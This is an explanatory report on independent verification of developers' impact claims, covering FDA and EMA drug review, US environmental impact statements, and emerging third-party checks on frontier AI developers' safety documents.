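# Independent verification of developers' impact claims, from drug and project approval to frontier AI

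## What do developers claim, and what does it take to verify a claim?

In most countries, a company needs official permission to sell a new drug, open a mine or carry passengers in a new type of aircraft. The body that grants it usually relies on evidence that the applicant gathered, paid for and wrote up. Independent verification means checking whether the applicant's claims are true, using evidence the applicant does not control. In this report, the developer is the applicant, in any industry, and the verifier is whoever does the checking: a regulator, a hired auditor, a certifier or an outside testing group. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers and companies began to build such checks for the most capable AI systems, whose developers still write most of the safety evidence.

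### Why the evidence comes from the developer

*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) points out that the firm an agency regulates is often the best source on a product's risks or the cost of reducing them. But a developer in that position has good reason to share the information that favours it and keep quiet about the rest.

The law also tends to make the developer bear the cost of proof, since the developer stands to profit from approval. In the United States, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires anyone applying to register a pesticide to submit or cite studies of its effects on health and the environment when people use it as the label directs. The agency reviews these studies and can demand more data if published research conflicts with the applicant's.

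A regulator can make two kinds of error: approving a bad product, or rejecting or delaying a good one. Carpenter and Ting give examples of both in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have long complained that it was slow to approve beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. One critic, William Wardell, estimated that the late arrival of a single drug caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the figure plausible but add that Wardell reached it without rigorous statistics and that they know of no replication. A regulator therefore needs a way to tell which claims are true, because distrusting every application would block or delay good products too.

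### Measurements, forecasts and arguments

A measurement describes something that has already happened, such as a trial of 2,000 patients in which those on the drug had a third fewer heart attacks than those on a placebo. The raw records exist on the day of the application, so a verifier can in principle catch an error straight away by redoing the calculation, matching the records to real patients or running another trial. But a measurement does not establish what happens outside the conditions in which it was made. In September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx worldwide, after about five years on sale, because a new trial in a different group of patients, those with colon polyps, found double the control group's rate of heart attack and stroke. An FDA epidemiologist, David Graham, suggested that the use of Vioxx in place of similar drugs had caused between 27,000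 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. Vioxx is Carpenter and Ting's leading example of a mistaken approval.

Forecasts are harder to verify. If a company promises that its mine will employ 800 people for twenty years, nobody can show the promise to be false on the day of the decision. A payroll count in year five can show that, but by then the mine exists, and the company may well blame a fall in the price of the metal. Before then, a verifier can only judge whether the forecast is plausible, by checking whether its assumptions are reasonable and whether similar mines met their forecasts. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2019), the international standard for bodies that check claims, uses "validation" for confirming that a claim about the future is plausible and "verification" for confirming that a claim about the past is truthful. Many people use "verification" for both, which does little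 harm as long as they remember that a forecast that passes may still turn out to be false.

An argument combines measurements, forecasts and assumptions into a conclusion, typically that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A critic can refute it before approval by finding a false premise or a step that does not follow. An accident can refute it later, but the absence of accidents proves little when the claimed risk is small. If a company argues that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 10,000 a year, but the true chance is one in 100, there is still about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. Whether a system is safe enough also depends on how much risk people ought to accept, which no test can settle. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations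 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would leave that choice to lawmakers and have verifiers apply the criteria they are given.

All of this applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.) Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, publish several kinds of document about their models. A system card reports a developer's tests of a model at release. These include capability evaluations, which test what the model can do and often whether it could help someone cause serious harm. A risk report is broader and gives the developer's own assessment of the danger its models pose. A safety framework sets out the developer's rules for which risks to measure and what to do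 when a model reaches a threshold. These documents contain all three kinds of claim. A test score is a measurement, the expectation that safeguards will hold against next year's attackers is a forecast, and the conclusion that the company may release the model is an argument.

### Four ways to check

Re-analysis means redoing the calculations from the developer's raw data instead of relying on the developer's summary. The EPA asks pesticide applicants for all their raw data for this purpose. Re-analysis catches arithmetic errors, selective exclusion of data, and statistical methods that make the results look better, but it cannot catch fabricated data because it uses the same data the developer supplied.

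Fresh testing avoids that problem because the verifier makes its own measurement. It costs more, and the verifier must be sure it is testing the right thing. SecureBio, a group that assesses AI models for biological risk, says it tests pre-release versions as close as possible to the public release, including the tools and reasoning settings. Shared tools are another risk. A National Research Council committee that studied how NASA checked its flight software warned in *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) that a tool shared by developer and verifier can hide an error from both. The committee wanted verifiers to test such tools separately.

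A verifier can also inspect how the developer produced its evidence, by visiting the laboratory, reading the protocol and logs, or interviewing staff. EPA inspectors audit laboratories to see whether they follow good laboratory practice. Inspection can expose fraud or carelessness that the final numbers don't show, but a developer can follow an orderly process and still make a bad product. The National Research Council committee thought that checkers needed to examine both process and product, because reviewing only the process misses problems and reviewing the product exhaustively costs too much.

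Finally, a verifier can review the argument, and may accept every number but still question whether the conclusion follows. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR found that the section did not adequately support that conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the published text. Such a finding does not establish whether the risk is low.

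The right check depends on the claim. For a drug trial, a regulator can use the first three checks in full. For a mine's job forecast, it can rerun the model and question the assumptions, but it can't take a fresh measurement until the mine goes ahead. A safety case needs a review of its argument and a different kind of check on each piece of supporting evidence, because sound reasoning from a wrong test score can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

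Brundage and colleagues distinguish between verification, evaluation and audit, which people often use interchangeably. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it, whether or not anybody has made a claim. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party, who gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard; it may involve both verification and evaluation. For example, an outside group that measures a model's skill at virology is evaluating the model, and it verifies a claim only if it compares the result with something the developer said. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, mixes verification and evaluation in its list of purposes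 for outside assessments. The list includes confirming a developer's claims, which is verification, along with adding an independent method and supplementing the developer's expertise, which are not.

### Four questions about independence

Verifiers often call themselves independent, which can mean several things. The National Research Council committee distinguished technical independence (people and tools from outside the development team), managerial independence (a separate chain of command, and freedom to decide what to test and how) and financial independence (a budget that the developers do not control). NASA's rule on independent software checks, *SWE-141*, still uses these three categories. A verifier can have one kind of independence without another. For example, one safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and stood outside the Shuttle programme,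 but the programme paid for part of its checking, so the committee counted it as managerially independent and financially dependent.

Verification is easier to compare across drugs, mines and AI models if we ask who chooses the verifier, who pays it, who controls its access to evidence, and who receives its report.

A developer that may choose its verifier can look for a lenient one, which gives verifiers who want the work a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Delegated certification goes further by handing the regulator's checking work to the company's own staff or to a private body.

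Whoever pays the verifier often also chooses it. Under an auditee-pays arrangement, the company being checked does both. The verifier may then soften its findings to keep the client, though how often this happens is an empirical question. The National Research Council committee also worried that managers would divert the verifiers' funding and leave them unable to finish.

A developer that controls access can undermine a verifier even if someone else chose and paid the verifier. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the two sides agree on access before a review begins, so that the developer cannot restrict it once the reviewers find something worrying. It also warns against giving the developer too much control over the reviewers' notes and records. Kalkar and colleagues would let an outside authority settle disputes over access and would make "insufficient evidence"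 a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding evidence. Access also includes the practical means to run tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) describe a joint exercise in 2025 in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but they found no record that it ran any of the models. Their definition requires an independent evaluator to be able to run and repeat its tests, keep doing so over time, and publish freely.

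If only the developer receives the report, others may never learn of a bad finding. The National Research Council committee wanted verifiers to give their findings to the development team and the managers above it at the same time. But publishing the full report can expose trade secrets and create security risks. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the company and an oversight body get everything, a panel settling a dispute get the relevant parts, and the public get a statement of what the verifier examined, the overall result and its limits. SecureBio has published some of its pre-release assessments separately from the developers.

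According to Kalkar and colleagues, the answer to all four questions in frontier AI is still largely "the developer". Several US bills would change this through independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess AI developers. However, the US Air Force told the National Research Council committee that the further a checking team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the people who could use them.

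### Two illustrations

The numbers in both examples are invented.

Suppose that a false figure in an application would win a developer an approval worth $200 million, that the chance of detection is 10%, and that the penalty is $500 million. The expected penalty is 0.10 × $500 million, or $50 million, so a company that cares only about money will misreport. In general, misreporting pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty.

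Here the temptation ends only if the chance of detection rises to 40% or the penalty rises to $2 billion, assuming the company keeps its gain when caught. If it also loses the $200 million gain, its total loss is $700 million, and a detection rate of about 29% is enough. Detection is less likely if the developer can dismiss the verifier or if the verifier sees only selected records.

A developer can also exploit a weak check without lying. Tetenov (2014) considers applicants who know their product does not work but pay for an honest trial in the hope of a lucky result. If the trial costs $50 million and approval brings in $1 billion, the gamble is profitable on average if useless products pass more than 5% of the time. Tetenov shows that if a regulator does not want to guess how many applicants are like this, its safest choice is to set the rate of false passes equal to the cost of the trial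 divided by the benefit of approval, which is 5% in this example.

The other example concerns how likely a product that passes is to be safe. In it, 700 of 1,000 products are safe. Two verifiers each pass 95% of the safe products, but the lax verifier also passes 80% of the unsafe ones, while the strict verifier passes only 20% of them.

| | Lax verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products passed (of 700) | 665 | 665 |
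| Unsafe products passed (of 300) | 240 | 60 |
| All products passed | 905 | 725 |
| Share of passed products that are safe | 73% | 92% |

A buyer who knew nothing about a product could already be 70% confident that it is safe. A pass from the lax verifier raises that confidence by about three percentage points, and a pass from the strict one raises it by about 22. Both verifiers treat safe products identically, so a buyer can't tell them apart from their results on safe products. Telling them apart requires some products already known to be bad, or a back-check, in which a second party repeats the measurement to test the first verifier.

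The 70% can also change, because developers consider the verifier when deciding what to submit. If the lax verifier's reputation attracted more unsafe products until only half of those submitted were safe, a buyer could be only 54% confident that a product that passed was safe, down from 70% with no check at all before the change. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a demanding regulator can deter developers from submitting the worst products but cannot screen out those that fall just below its standard.

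## How do drug regulators check a company's trial results?

The FDA's review of new drugs, which some people want to copy for AI models, is one of the most thorough checks any regulator makes of a developer's measurements. FDA reviewers redo the company's calculations from individual patients' records, inspect some of the clinics that ran the trials, and question the company's argument that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They do not run a new trial. Instead, the FDA has traditionally expected the company to show the drug's effect in two separate trials, though it is now moving away from this.

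To win approval, a company needs "substantial evidence" that its drug works. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for applicants, gives the legal definition as well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect the company claims. The studies need a control group because patients may recover on their own or feel better because they expect to, and doctors may judge their progress too hopefully.

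### The trial plan and the public register

Before a company gives a new drug to people in the United States, it must send the FDA its plan and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. Later, the company usually meets the FDA to discuss the design of the large "pivotal" trials that will decide the application, before they begin. Reviewers ask who will be in the control group, whether patients will be assigned to groups at random, whether patients and doctors will know who got the drug, and which outcome, called the primary endpoint, will be used to judge success.

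This early review can catch a trial that would prove little even if the company ran it perfectly. The FDA's guide gives the example of a trial meant to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one. If both groups of patients do equally well, either both drugs worked or neither did. Settling the endpoint in advance also stops the company from choosing its measure of success after seeing the results. Suppose a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance, the usual limit, of appearing to work on any one outcome. If the company measures 20 unrelated outcomes and reports the best, that chance rises to about 40%.

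Since 2007, US law has also required companies to enter most drug trials in a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, at about the time they start, so outsiders can compare the planned endpoint with the one the company later reports. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, the year the register opened, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. The register may explain only part of this fall, because treatments and ordinary care also changed over those decades.

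A register also depends on people posting their results. Kaplan (2026) examined the 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024, in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*. On average, results took longer to appear than the one year the law allows.

The FDA has less need of the public register, because companies send it their trial plans and results whether or not they publish them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured what journals leave out by comparing the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published articles. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and only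 3 appeared as negative. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective on average than the FDA's data did. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

### Re-analysis from patients' records

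After the trials, the company sends the FDA its reports and the datasets that contain a record for each patient. The FDA's statisticians rerun the main calculations, then change the assumptions to see whether the result holds.

In an invented example, a company gives its drug to 200 patients and a placebo to another 200. In the drug group 120 patients improve and 40 drop out, while in the placebo group 110 improve and 10 drop out. If the company ignores the dropouts, 75% of patients improve on the drug and 58% on the placebo. If the statistician counts every dropout as a failure, the figures are 60% and 55%, and the drug's advantage falls from 17 percentage points to 5. A summary that gives only the first pair of figures can be arithmetically correct, but the reviewer needs the patients' records to work out the second.

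Jay Siegel, then head of an FDA review office, described the rest of the work at a workshop summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999). Reviewers checked whether the trial had followed its own plan. They compared clinics with one another, early patients with late ones, and the summary tables with the detailed listings. They also rechecked medical judgements, such as the cause of a patient's death. Siegel said reviewers frequently spent half or more of their time on whether the data were valid. This was one official's estimate from the 1990s, and nobody had timed the work, but it gives an idea of how much labour serious re-analysis takes. He added that the depth of the check varied considerably within the FDA, partly because of deadlines and workload.

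### Inspecting the clinics

The company's dataset may be wrong, so FDA inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare the data with the original medical records. They can find missing consent forms, unreported side effects and patients who did not meet the entry rules.

The most detailed public figures are old. At the same workshop, David Lepay, who ran the FDA's inspection division, gave the results of 302 US inspections in 1997. Inspectors found nothing wrong at 40% of clinics, faults the investigator could correct at 56%, and major violations at 3%. They found major violations in 17% of inspections abroad. A US inspection took about 70 hours and cost $7,350.

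Because of the cost, the FDA could inspect only a small share of clinics. For 37 new drugs approved in 1997, its inspectors visited 180 US clinics. They visited between 2 and 13 per application, although many applications involved scores of clinics. Overall, the FDA made about 350 inspections a year, and there were more than 30,000 investigators. It chose the clinics that mattered most to the result, often those with the most patients. That is a sensible way to protect a particular decision, but Lepay pointed out that it leaves the FDA unable to say how common misconduct is among investigators in general.

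If inspectors find serious problems at a clinic, the FDA considers whether they cast doubt on the whole trial. If they don't, it checks whether the result holds without that clinic's patients. The FDA has the patients' records, so it can exclude that clinic's data and rerun the analysis.

Workshop participants also heard about six investigators who had committed serious misconduct, one of whom had worked on 91 applications for 47 companies. According to the FDA, proper monitoring by the companies should have revealed most of the violations, but no company reported any of the six. Some companies had left the suspect data out of their own applications and let the investigator keep working, which the rules at the time allowed. A developer's internal checks can therefore protect its own application without protecting anyone else from the same investigator.

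### Fabricated studies and Good Laboratory Practice

Before a drug reaches people, companies test it on animals, and for a long time the FDA mostly trusted the laboratories' reports. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories was one of the largest private testing laboratories in the United States and worked for makers of drugs, pesticides and other chemicals. In 1976 FDA investigators discovered that it had been inventing results. Among other things, staff had replaced animals that died with new ones without recording it. Government reviewers later rejected most of the studies they audited, and in 1983 a jury convicted three of the laboratory's former managers.

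The FDA responded to this and to problems at other laboratories with its Good Laboratory Practice rules, completed in 1978, which make fabricated results harder to hide. Each study must have a written plan and a named director responsible for it, and the laboratory must keep the raw data and specimens so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened. The laboratory must also have a quality assurance unit whose staff take no part in the study. In the previous section's terms, that unit has some managerial independence but no financial independence, since the laboratory pays it.

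Fraud at contract research firms, which run studies for drug companies, has continued. In 2021 the FDA concluded that two Indian firms, Synchron Research Services and Panexcell Clinical Lab, had produced false data, and told drug companies to repeat the firms' studies elsewhere. The studies tested whether generic drugs reached the same levels in volunteers' blood as the original brands. The FDA had inspected both firms and analysed their data, and it found blood-level curves that matched too closely to come from different people. Re-analysis usually cannot expose invented data, as the previous section explained, but it can when a firm has copied results. In 2022 European regulators recommended suspending about 100 generic medicines that relied on Synchron's work. One dishonest firm can damage many applications at once, and a regulator that checks each application separately may take years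 to notice the fraud.

### Advice, decision and duties after approval

For difficult applications the FDA may call an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the FDA's reviewers in public and then vote. The committee can catch a weak argument that the FDA's own staff have accepted, but the FDA does not have to follow its advice. In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. One of the drug's two pivotal trials seemed to show a benefit and the other did not. On the main question of whether the evidence was enough, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA's statistical reviewer also objected. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it cleared a protein called amyloid from patients' brains.

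When the FDA refuses an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. For decades it kept most of these letters secret, so investors and patients relied on what the company chose to announce. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (2015), FDA researchers Lurie, Chahal and colleagues compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases included only 14% of the points in the letters. Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release did. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past letters for drugs it had later approved. In September it added 89 others, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new ones promptly. Outsiders can now compare a company's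 account of a refusal with the FDA's, though this does not improve the FDA's own checking.

Some harms appear only after approval, when a drug reaches far more people than any trial does, including people who have other illnesses or take other medicines. Companies must send the FDA reports of serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the FDA can order further studies. These reports and studies can reveal harms too rare to show up in a trial of a few thousand patients. But a report does not establish that the drug caused the harm, and doctors do not report every case.

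### Surrogate endpoints and late trials

Aducanumab's approval rested on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory result or scan that stands in for what patients care about, such as living longer or remembering more. Surrogates save time, since a tumour may shrink years before anyone can tell whether patients live longer, but a drug may change the surrogate without helping the patient. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted death. In a later comparison of about 1,500 patients in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 given a placebo.

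Re-analysis and inspection would not have caught this mistake, because the heartbeat measurements were accurate. The mistake was inferring an effect on survival from an effect on heartbeats.

Under accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Part of the check therefore happens after approval, when the company is already selling the drug and has less reason to hurry. The inspector general of the US health department found 104 accelerated approvals with incomplete confirmatory trials (*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, 2022). In 35 of these, at least one trial had passed its original deadline. Later in 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require the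 confirmatory trial to be under way before approval.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, granted from 2013 to 2017, in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). Yet the FDA had given 29 of the 46 regular approval, partly because it accepted another surrogate endpoint as confirmation. Biogen stopped selling its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial early, so the trial will not establish whether the drug benefits patients.

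### How the European Medicines Agency compares

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates drug reviews for the European Union. Experts from national regulators assess the application, a committee gives an opinion, and the European Commission decides. EMA has traditionally relied on the company's own analyses more than the FDA has. EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* explains that companies send either summaries or lists of patients' data as PDF files, which are awkward to analyse. European regulators may ask for usable data but have not done so routinely.

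In 2022 EMA began a pilot in which companies could volunteer their patient-level data. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* reports on the first five applications, up to December 2023. In a survey, 83% of respondents saw some benefit in having the data from the start. They thought assessors could answer some questions themselves instead of sending them to the company, and better understand complicated applications. 93% saw a benefit for choosing which clinics to inspect. These are participants' opinions and do not show that any decision improved. The pilot also exposed a shortage of statistical programmers and other specialists, and national regulators differed widely in their expertise.

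EMA has since declared the pilot successful and extended it indefinitely. Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data* reports that the agency hopes to receive raw trial data routinely by 2028.

The two agencies rarely reach different decisions, though one might expect them to disagree often if re-analysis matters so much. Officials from both looked at 107 applications that each agency had decided on between 2014 and 2016. According to *EMA and FDA historically agree*, a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA at first declined eight drugs that EMA approved, and EMA at first declined one that the FDA approved, so they agreed on about 92% of first decisions. After companies had resubmitted or appealed, the agencies differed on only two drugs, both approved by EMA alone, and agreement rose to 98%.

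This could mean that re-analysis seldom turns an approval into a rejection. But companies that apply to both agencies know that the FDA will have the patients' records and probably prepare their evidence accordingly, so EMA may benefit from a check that only the FDA makes. Both agencies also approve most applications, which by itself produces high agreement. The sample leaves out drugs that went to only one agency. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* counted 814 FDA approvals for rare diseases from 2011 to 2023, a third of which had no European authorisation for the same use, though some of that gap may reflect where companies chose to apply. The two agencies can also agree and both be wrong, because they read the same company's evidence.

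The agencies sometimes inspect the same place, which allows a closer comparison. *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings* (Sellers, Mihaescu and colleagues, 2022) found 49 such pairs of inspections from 2009 to 2015, 26 of them at clinics. The study counted the agencies as agreeing if both found at least one fault in the same broad area, and left out clinics where neither found one.

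| Area of fault | Clinics where both found faults | Clinics where only one did | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the trial plan | 22 | 3 | 88% | 82% |
| Documentation | 17 | 8 | 68% | 64% |
| Protection of patients | 11 | 8 | 58% | 40% |
| Handling of the study drug | 10 | 13 | 43% | 45% |

The first four columns come from Sellers and colleagues, who concluded that the findings were comparable. The last column, calculated from their counts, estimates how often the agencies would agree if each found faults at the same number of clinics as it did, but the two sets of clinics were unrelated. The real agreement is much higher than that only for the protection of patients, and 26 clinics are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 88% is high mainly because nearly every clinic had departed from its trial plan in some way. European inspectors recorded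 320 faults at these clinics and American inspectors recorded 170, partly because European inspectors apply more detailed rules on documents. An inspection seems to be good at showing that a clinic has faults, but a second team may well find different ones.

### Changes at the FDA in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the journal article *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* announced that the FDA would normally ask for one pivotal trial instead of two. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, wrote it with Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products. The law has allowed approval on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" since 1997, and the FDA was already using that option widely. Kaplan's study of new drugs found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on a single study.

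A second trial protects against problems such as a bad clinic, an unusual group of patients and plain luck. The protection against luck is the easiest to calculate. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. Suppose that only one in ten of the drugs that reach this stage works, and that a working drug passes a trial 90% of the time. Then 20% of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless, but fewer than 1% of those that pass two are. If half of the drugs work, only about 3% of those that pass a single trial are useless.

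The change also affects which companies apply. Tetenov considers companies that know their drug is useless but hope for a lucky result. For them, a single $50 million trial would be worth running if approval would bring in more than $2 billion. If they needed two successes, and paid for the second trial only after passing the first, approval would have to bring in about $82 billion.

How much protection is lost depends on what the FDA accepts as confirmatory evidence. Its draft guide of June 2026 lists, among other things, trials in related diseases, evidence from similar drugs, and knowledge of how the disease develops without treatment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that under the guide the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient if a drug seemed unlikely to work before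 the trial, and that the FDA may accept a weaker result if other evidence is strong. This is statistically sound, but someone has to judge how likely the drug was to work before the trial, and the company will argue for a high figure.

The future of the one-trial policy is uncertain. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials worried about how the agency had developed and announced it. Makary resigned in May, and Prasad has also left. Turow (2026) warned in *FDA Leadership Upheaval* that a successor could easily reverse policies that Makary had announced without formal rules. The draft guide gives the one-trial policy a firmer basis, but it isn't binding. RAPS's *This Week* reported in November that the FDA had shelved another of Makary's projects, which promised reviews in one to two months for selected drugs.

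Meanwhile, the FDA has fewer people to do the checking. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, but said that drug reviewers and inspectors would be spared. Many staff left anyway, some through early retirement. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported in November 2026 that the agency was still rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions and that companies were finding it harder to deal with. According to Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, the government named Brenner acting commissioner on 30 November after withdrawing its nominee for the permanent post. The FDA also has deadlines for its reviews, which it agreed with industry in return for fees. Siegel's remark about deadlines and workload suggests that if the agency meets these deadlines with fewer reviewers, they will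 spend less time on the data. Outsiders would find this hard to detect from the approvals alone.

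## Who writes an environmental assessment, and how often do its predictions hold?

Most claims in an environmental assessment are forecasts, whereas the FDA mostly checks measurements. A company that wants to open a mine or lay a railway has to predict how the project will affect rivers, wildlife and neighbours. Researchers who went back to finished projects found few forecasts that were plainly wrong, but many that they could not check. The United States, which began this kind of assessment in 1970, has been letting developers do more of the writing.

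### How an impact statement comes about

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Granting a permit can count as a major action, so the law covers many private projects, such as a mine on federal land. If a project is of a kind that normally has no significant effect, the agency can usually skip the analysis. Otherwise, if the agency expects no significant effects or is unsure, it prepares a short environmental assessment. If it expects significant effects, it must prepare a full environmental impact statement.

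The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) summarises what the law requires in a full environmental impact statement. The statement must cover the project's reasonably foreseeable effects, any unavoidable harm, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including not building at all. It must also weigh short-term use of the land against its long-term productivity and identify any resources the project would permanently use up.

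For a mine, the agency announces that it is preparing a statement and invites comments. Specialists survey the site to establish a baseline, then predict how the mine will change it, for example how far pumping will lower the water table. They propose mitigation (measures to avoid, reduce or make up for the harm) and predict how much harm will remain. Finally, they judge whether what remains is "significant". The agency publishes the statement and makes its decision.

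NEPA does not prohibit an agency from approving a harmful project if the agency has considered the harm, though other laws may. Under NEPA alone, an impact statement is valuable because it informs officials and the public, so the accuracy of its forecasts matters a good deal.

### From a disinterested contractor to the developer

From 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, set NEPA rules for all federal agencies. An agency had to write the impact statement itself or choose a contractor to write it. The contractor had to sign a statement that it had no financial or other interest in the outcome, and the agency had to evaluate the work independently and take responsibility for it.

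The Council on Environmental Quality's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981) describes an arrangement in which the developer signed the contract and paid the consulting firm, but the agency selected the firm and the firm answered to the agency. This avoids the main weakness of having auditees pay their auditors.

The council defined an "interest" broadly. A firm was disqualified if it had been promised later design or construction work, or if the project was known to benefit its other clients, as when a new highway would make a client's shopping centre profitable. A firm without such a promise could still bid for work on the project after approval, and might well hope for that work while writing the statement. Some agencies were stricter. In *The Conflict of Interest Problem in EIS Preparation*, Hansen, Wolff and McCold quote a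 1997 Department of Energy contract that barred the winning firm for five years from any departmental work stemming directly from its assessments.

But the courts left a large gap in the rule. In a 1989 case about a cargo terminal in Maine, a judge held that only firms that prepared the statement had to sign a disclosure, not those that wrote background papers for it. In a 1994 case about a Kansas highway, one consultant had supplied information on land use, possible routes and economic effects. It owned land near the project, and many of its clients stood to gain from the road. The judge called the consultant "merely a participant". Hansen and colleagues thought this stretched the distinction to its limit. They also doubted that disclosure could do more than reveal conflicts, since everybody has interests of some kind.

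So even under the old rule, people with a stake in a project could supply much of the evidence. In 2020 the council let developers, or contractors working for them, draft the impact statement itself under the agency's direction. They had to disclose any interest in the project, but having one did not disqualify them.

In 2023, Congress added Section 107(f) to NEPA, which tells agencies to set up procedures that let a project's sponsor prepare the environmental document under the agency's supervision. The agency must "independently evaluate" the document and take responsibility for its contents. *Having the Fox Guard the Henhouse?*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that this creates a clear conflict of interest because the applicant will always favour its own project. It also points out that the law sets tighter conditions for state agencies that write statements for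 federally funded projects than for private companies.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had told the Council on Environmental Quality to issue central rules under the National Environmental Policy Act. The council removed the rules that April, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final. The council had received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and made no changes in response. Agencies now write their own procedures and can choose whether to use the council's template.

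The Interior Department's version keeps the old standard for contractors that work for the agency but applies a weaker one to those that work for the developer:

| | Central rule of 1978 | Interior now: agency's contractor | Interior now: developer's contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the contractor | Agency | Agency | Developer |
| Financial interest in the project | Must have none | Must have none | Must disclose any |
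| Who evaluates the document | Agency | Agency | Agency |

This has some logic, because a developer obviously has an interest in its own project, and a rule against interests would ban developers from writing their own assessments. But it means that the least independent writers face the weaker requirement, and the agency's evaluation has to compensate for that.

Section 112 of NEPA, added in 2025, lets a developer pay 125% of the expected cost of preparing the environmental review document in return for a shorter deadline, according to an article in the National Law Review. The developer must say in its application whether it intends to write the document itself.

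### What "independently evaluate" requires

Interior's rules give the department real power over a developer's draft. The company must hand over all relevant studies, surveys and technical reports and certify that the material is complete. An official must verify that the analysis, including its methods, meets the department's standards, and record the review in writing. If the department lacks the right expert, it can turn to another agency. The official can ask for more information, change the methods or refuse to use the document, and the company may not write the final decision.

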